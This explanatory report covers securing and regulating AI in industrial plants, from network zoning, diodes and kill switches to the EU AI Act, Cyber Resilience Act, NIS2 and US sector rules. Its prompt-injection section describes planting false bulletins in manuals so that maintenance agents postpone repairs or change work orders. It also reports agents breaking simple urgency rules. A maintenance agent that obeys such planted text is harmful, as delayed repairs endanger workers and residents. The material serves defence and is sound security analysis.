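IEC 62443 is the main international series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. Under these standards, an owner groups equipment with similar security needs into zones, which are connected by conduits. The pump's PLC and operator screen could form one zone, the safety instrumented system another, the historian a third and the AI service a fourth. The AI zone then needs only one conduit, to carry data from the historian.

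The standard also has four security levels, from protection against accidental misuse (level 1) to protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources (level 4). Unlike the similar-looking safety integrity levels, they do not represent failure probabilities, so an owner cannot adjust an accident rate by a set factor when a zone meets level 3.

A data diode enforces one-way export in hardware, for example with a light transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other. A firewall that allows only outgoing connections is cheaper, but replies still come back through it, and a wrong rule can let an intruder in. Since a request to resend a lost message cannot travel back through a diode, the sender should number its messages so that gaps are visible. CISA and its partners recommend one-way transfer of data to business networks, with a buffer in between where staff can audit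 the data.

One-way export suits a forecast because people return the result to the plant as a work order. It cannot support a remote AI that controls the pump, because the AI's commands have to reach the plant. An AI that controls the pump should run inside the plant, behind the guard and the independent trip.

### Signed models, vendor terms and the off switch

A digital signature lets the plant's computer check that a model file is identical to the one an approved person signed. It does not show that the model is accurate, or that nobody poisoned its training data. The plant should therefore add its own signature after testing the model, and the computer should load only files that carry both signatures.

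CISA and its partners note that some OT devices now include AI that may need an internet connection. They advise owners to ask suppliers for a software bill of materials (a list of the product's components) and for the location where the model runs. The contract should also state:

- where the supplier stores plant data and how it encrypts them
- whether the supplier may train models on those data
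- whether the product works on site without continuous access to the supplier's cloud
- who handles an incident, and what the owner may audit.

Foreign suppliers may have to obey their own governments, even against the customer's interests. A contract cannot prevent that, so the safest course is to withhold data that would help an attacker.

The bench test in the table can show whether the product matches the contract. If a forecasting tool is supposed to work on site but stops when engineers block the internet, the supplier should explain why. The engineers should also record every address the tool tries to reach.

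The switch that disables the AI must work without the supplier's cloud, because an intruder may control that cloud. Staff could test the switch on 50 pumps whose failure would harm nobody, and time how long manual vibration rounds take to cover all 50. For an AI controller, they can include the switch in the hardware-in-the-loop tests. The switch also needs protection, because an attacker may want to turn off an AI that is about to report a fault. Using it should require a login and alert the control room.

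### Prompt injection through manuals and logs

Prompt injection is text that a language model mistakes for an instruction. An attacker can type it to the model (direct injection) or, as *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) explains, hide it in a document, email or record that the model later reads (indirect injection). If the model is part of an agent, the text can also change which tool the agent uses and what values it enters.

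An AI maintenance agent might read a manual, check the pump's forecast and draft a work order. A false service bulletin in the document library could cause it to postpone the repair. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) examines language models that write new industrial documents from existing ones, where false information in one file could affect later work. It found no earlier literature on targeted injection into such documents.

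Arunkumar and colleagues provide some of the first measurements of attacks on maintenance agents. They wrote 200 false passages intended to change how urgently an agent treated a machine, and tested them on Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. The attacks succeeded in 39 per cent of cases with an ordinary prompt and 29 per cent with a defensive one.

A fixed program then worked out the correct urgency from the sensor-based forecast and rejected any work order with a different urgency. No attack on urgency succeeded after that, but the researchers explain that this follows from the design, since they defined success as an urgency that differed from the program's answer. The program did little against passages that changed the part number, the technician or the date, which still succeeded in 16 per cent of cases. A second program that tracked where each value came from stopped those too, but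 the combined system sent 24 per cent of the attacked cases to a person.

When the forecast itself was false, the fixed program raised the share of harmful decisions from 54 to 88 per cent. Without the program, the agent sometimes chose a harmless inspection, but the program rejected that choice and made the agent follow the false forecast. Adding the check against earlier forecasts cut the share to 12 per cent. An owner who protects the agent's text but not its sensor data could therefore end up worse off.

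The agents were also unreliable when they were not under attack. Five models broke a three-line rule about urgency in 41 to 65 per cent of ordinary cases, usually by asking for an inspection when the rule called for immediate maintenance or no maintenance. If a plant can write its decision rule in three lines, an ordinary program should apply it, and the language model should only find documents and draft text.

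These figures come from small models and invented passages, and larger models may resist better. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), which studies security logs in office IT, reports that models like those companies now deploy largely resist direct injection. This is less reassuring for a maintenance agent, which is more likely to receive instructions disguised as ordinary records.

CISA and its partners list prompt injection among the risks specific to AI and recommend inspecting both prompts and outputs. A plant can also restrict the agent to manuals that engineers have approved and require a person to approve each work order before the agent issues it. To test these limits, staff can put a harmless false instruction in a copy of the document library, such as a request to inspect a pump that does not exist. If a work order for that pump appears in the test system, the agent is not ready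 for use in the live system.

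## Legal duties in the European Union and the United States

One European Union law covers both a bank's credit model and some of the AI in a waterworks, whereas the United States regulates each sector separately. Neither jurisdiction imposes heavy duties on maintenance forecasting merely because it uses AI. The duties depend on what the system does, what happens if it fails and who operates it.

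The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) reserves its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains that Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Infrastructure AI is listed only if it is a safety component. Annex I covers AI in products that already have EU safety laws, such as lifts and pressure equipment. AI that is such a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the law requires a third-party conformity assessment (a check by an outside body before sale).

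### Credit scoring and infrastructure under the AI Act

The Act places most duties on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. Providers in both sectors must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and achieve suitable accuracy and security. They must also test the system against metrics and thresholds they set in advance.

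Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), training data must be "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose. A lender would check whether the data include enough applicants from each group, and a water company would check whether they include enough pumps of each type and age. Providers must look for biases that could affect health and safety as well as those that could cause discrimination. A safety camera that detects some workers less reliably than others would therefore be a problem under the same article as a biased credit model.

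| Question | Credit scoring | Safety component of critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Do the core duties on risk, data, testing and oversight apply? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the AI Act require an outside body to check it? | No | No, unless a product law also applies |
| Must the deployer assess effects on fundamental rights (Article 27)? | Yes | No |
| Can an affected person demand an explanation (Article 86)? | Yes, for a decision with significant effects | No |
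| Where does the provider register it? | EU database | National register |
| Can the provider argue that a listed use poses no significant risk? | Not if the system profiles people | Yes, but rarely with success |

In the Article 27 assessment, a lender describes who the model will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and how people can complain. The 2026 amendments let the lender refer to its existing data-protection assessment instead of repeating it. Article 86 lets a refused applicant ask what part the AI played in the decision and what the main elements of the decision were. This is similar to the right to a statement of reasons under Regulation B in the United States.

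Both articles expressly exempt critical infrastructure, and the amendments kept those exemptions. The exemptions make sense for a pressure sensor, which makes no decision about a person, but are harder to defend when infrastructure AI distributes a service among people. If a water company uses AI to rank neighbourhoods for pipe replacement, the ranking is probably not a safety component, so it is not high-risk as infrastructure. If it is a safety component, the exemptions apply. Either way, residents of the lowest-ranked neighbourhoods have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

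The last row of the table refers to a filter in Article 6(3) for listed systems that pose no significant risk. A lawyer quoted in ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* says the filter never applies to a system that profiles people, such as one used for credit decisions. The filter will rarely help infrastructure operators either, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), because a system that directly protects a plant does more than the minor tasks the filter covers.

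### What counts as a safety component

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency, convenience or quality control does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

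For infrastructure, McCann FitzGerald lists two further conditions from the draft guidance. The AI must serve digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and the government must have designated the operator as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same pressure sensor could therefore be high-risk at a designated water company but not at one without that designation.

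The guidance comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, before the Omnibus was final. The Commission states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### A predictor that only schedules repairs

The forecast for the reactor's cooling pump is unlikely to be high-risk. Chemical production is not on the Annex III list, however dangerous the reactor. The pump is a product under machinery law, but an ordinary process pump does not need a third-party assessment. (A pump for an explosive atmosphere may need one.)

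The same predictor at a designated water company is harder to classify. The online examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* exclude a maintenance predictor for gas pipelines because it does not control safety functions and the existing safety systems work independently. They also exclude a road-maintenance predictor because it is one of several precautions. But the draft guidelines count detecting a need for maintenance as a safety function if neglecting that maintenance may directly compromise the infrastructure.

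The two positions are compatible if the test is whether other protections would still prevent harm. A water company that keeps its inspections and automatic trips can argue that the predictor is only an extra precaution. That argument is much weaker if the company cancels inspections because it trusts the predictor. The assessor should therefore also keep the hazard analysis as legal evidence.

### A predictor that sets safety inspections

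A model that decides how often staff test an automatic shut-off valve is more likely to be a safety component. The European Commission counts detecting a need for maintenance or inspection as a safety function where omitting the work may cause physical harm, and gives the example of AI that detects wear in safety-related parts. Even if a supplier called the product an efficiency tool, it would still qualify as a safety component if its failure endangered people.

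For a designated gas or water company, the main uncertainty is how to interpret the word "directly" in the infrastructure guidance. A wrong test date leaves a faulty valve in place until someone needs it, but does not itself burst a pipe. The Commission's examples also exclude a forecast of electricity-grid imbalances because it has no direct link to harm, although the Commission acknowledges that a malfunction could affect grid stability. Under the final Omnibus, the test is only whether a failure "would endanger health and safety", so a court might take a broader view than the draft.

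In a chemical plant, software in the maintenance office may or may not be a component of the valve or vessel. The draft says that an add-on or remote service can be one if all the other conditions are met. Many pressure vessels need a third-party assessment, so the supplier of a model that sets their inspections should get legal advice before assuming that the Act does not apply.

The plant owner can also take on the provider's duties unintentionally. For example, a water company might buy a tool for scheduling repairs and later use it to extend the interval between valve tests. If the new use makes the tool high-risk, Article 25 treats the water company as its provider. Under the Omnibus, the original supplier must normally give the company its documentation, known failure modes and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.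 The company should read the supplier's terms before changing the test interval.

### AI that performs a machine's safety function

A camera that stops a robot when someone enters its cell is clearly a safety component, because it is meant to prevent injury and someone could be hurt if it failed to detect them. The draft guidelines use almost the same example.

It is less clear whether an AI controller that saves energy qualifies as a safety component. The Commission's draft discusses software that improves combustion in a household gas appliance. Efficiency is not a safety function, but the software still qualifies if the appliance's design means that a failure could release carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire. By the same reasoning, the AI that fills the solvent tank could qualify if its failure could cause a dangerous spill. An independent trip would help the supplier argue that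 the AI does not qualify, but the draft does not explain how reliable the trip has to be.

These legal categories don't match the usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469. A pump forecast that affects safety indirectly is at level C even if it is not a safety component in law. An owner should still keep the engineering evidence when a lawyer concludes that the system is not high-risk.

### The 2026 dates

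The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. The new dates fall close to those of two other EU laws that apply to industrial equipment.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers' reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
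| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for Annex III uses, including credit scoring and critical infrastructure |
| 11 December 2027 | Remaining duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for AI in regulated products; latest date for new AI requirements in machinery law |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

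Other systems in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The Act's recitals treat such a change as similar to a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. An older predictor may never have had such an assessment, so it is hard to say whether routine retraining counts. An owner who keeps a record of each version can at least show what changed.

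### How the Omnibus changed machinery law

Before the Omnibus, a machine with AI in a safety function had to meet technical requirements in both the AI Act and machinery law. The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act. AI in machinery can still be high-risk, but most of the AI Act no longer applies to it directly. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

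The European Parliament wanted to move all the product laws out of Section A. The Council of the EU (2026), which represents national governments, refused because this would largely exempt those sectors from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future. The same objection applies to machinery until the Commission acts. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that studies occupational risks, describes the aim as reorganising the duties without removing them, but adds that the result depends on what the Commission writes. In the meantime, manufacturers may use AI Act standards to show compliance, once those standards exist.

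Pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres stayed in Section A, so one plant may have AI under both arrangements. A camera that guards a robot would follow the Machinery Regulation, while AI that predicts runaway pressure in a reactor and shuts off the feed could face the AI Act's requirements directly. A supplier that sells one product for both uses will have to prepare evidence for both laws.

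### Third-party assessment of self-evolving safety functions

The Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006. It requires a third-party assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A machine that contains a system with such behaviour also needs this assessment, but only for that system.

The manufacturer has three options, all involving an outside body called a notified body. The notified body can examine the design, after which the manufacturer ensures that each unit matches it; approve and monitor the manufacturer's whole quality system; or check each machine individually. Manufacturers of some other dangerous machines may assess their own products if they fully apply the official standards, but this option is not available for self-evolving safety functions.

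It is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a machine-learning model that is trained during development and does not change in use. A manufacturer could argue that freezing the model avoids the third-party assessment. A cautious buyer should ask for an outside assessment anyway, because a frozen model can still fail to detect people.

Under the Regulation's general safety requirements, software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety decisions and keep the data for a year. Machines must keep a log of safety-software versions for five years after each upload. After an accident, investigators could use these records to find out which version was running and what it decided. Manufacturers must also protect safety-related hardware, software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption.

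### The Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, from PLCs to on-site software, and places its duties mainly on manufacturers. They must assess security risks and sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must also list the main software components and provide security updates during a support period, normally at least five years.

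Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers that learn of an actively exploited vulnerability to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's security requirements, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them.

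The secure-default rule addresses the weak passwords that attackers exploited in the July 2026 water attacks. But most of the Act will not apply to products already sold by December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them. A PLC installed in 2026 could still be running in 2040. Even for a new PLC, five years of updates would cover only part of its life, so the buyer should negotiate a longer period. A forecasting service that runs entirely in the cloud may fall outside the Act.

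NIS2, an EU directive on network security, may apply to the reactor's owner even if none of the plant's AI is high-risk, because it covers energy, drinking water, waste water, chemicals and several kinds of manufacturing. Covered organisations must manage security risks, including those from suppliers, and prepare to keep operating during an incident. Senior managers must approve the measures and can be liable for failures. For a significant incident, the organisation must give an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of the notification.

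NIS2 generally exempts organisations with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover, but it covers designated critical entities of any size. Each EU country applies the directive through its own law, and many governments missed the October 2024 deadline for passing one, so an owner with plants in several countries has to check the law in each.

### Voluntary guidance and binding rules in the United States

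The AI guidance from CISA and its partners and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework are both voluntary, but an owner can make either binding on a supplier by contract. Most of the binding federal rules for plants predate modern AI and do not mention it, but they can still apply to what it does.

For a chemical plant, the most relevant is the process safety management standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). It covers plants that hold more than set amounts of certain hazardous chemicals. The owner must analyse process hazards, follow good engineering practice when deciding how often to inspect equipment, and review most changes to equipment and procedures before making them. An owner who lets a model double the interval between valve tests has to justify the new interval under this standard, whether or not anyone calls the model a safety component. (The EU's Seveso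 III Directive imposes similar duties on sites with large stocks of dangerous substances.)

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory security standards for the high-voltage electricity grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. The standards require owners to control access, manage changes to software settings, plan for incidents and address risks from suppliers. Requirements are stricter for systems with a greater potential effect on the grid, and penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The standards do not cover most local distribution networks.

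The standards mainly protect equipment whose loss or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. An AI that adjusts a generator's output could meet that test, but a forecast of bearing failure in 30 days normally would not. If the forecasting computer is on the same protected network as the generator's controls, many of the requirements apply to it too. Moving the computer outside that network reduces the legal burden and gives intruders fewer opportunities.

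### The withdrawn requirement for water utilities

Water utilities have no comparable federal standards. In March 2023, the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of public water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two water-industry associations joined them. They argued that the EPA had created a new rule without the proper procedure and exceeded its authority. A federal appeals court suspended the requirement in July 2023, and the EPA withdrew it that October, before the court had decided the case.

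A 2018 US law still requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their computer systems, and to prepare an emergency plan. They must certify to the EPA every five years that they have done so. The law does not specify which weaknesses they must fix. Braham, one of the Minnesota cities attacked in July 2026, is below the threshold.

### Whether small operators should face stricter duties

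The best argument for stricter duties is that residents bear the harm and cannot choose another water supplier. The July attacks also exploited basic weaknesses that voluntary advice had not removed. In May 2024, the EPA reported that more than 70 per cent of the water systems it had recently inspected did not fully comply with the 2018 law, and that some still used default passwords.

Cost is the main argument against such duties. Suppose a compliance programme costs $50,000 a year. That is about $71 per household in a city with 700 households, but 71 cents in a city with 70,000. A small utility may have only two or three operators, and paperwork would take them away from maintaining pumps and water quality. State inspectors may also lack the skills to judge a control network. The money would achieve little at a utility with no controller that outsiders can reach.

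These are strong objections to a full compliance programme but weak ones to a few specific duties. The law could require a small utility to keep its controllers off the public internet, replace default passwords and practise running its pumps by hand. It should require contractors to give each customer a list of the modems they install. The grid standards already vary requirements by potential effect. The American Water Works Association, which opposed the EPA's 2023 requirement, has supported a similar model for water, in which the industry writes the standards and the EPA approves them.

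For AI, the supplier should bear more of the burden because it can spread the cost of testing over many customers. A utility with three operators cannot evaluate a neural network, but it can keep doing the inspections it did before and refuse to let the network write to its controllers.
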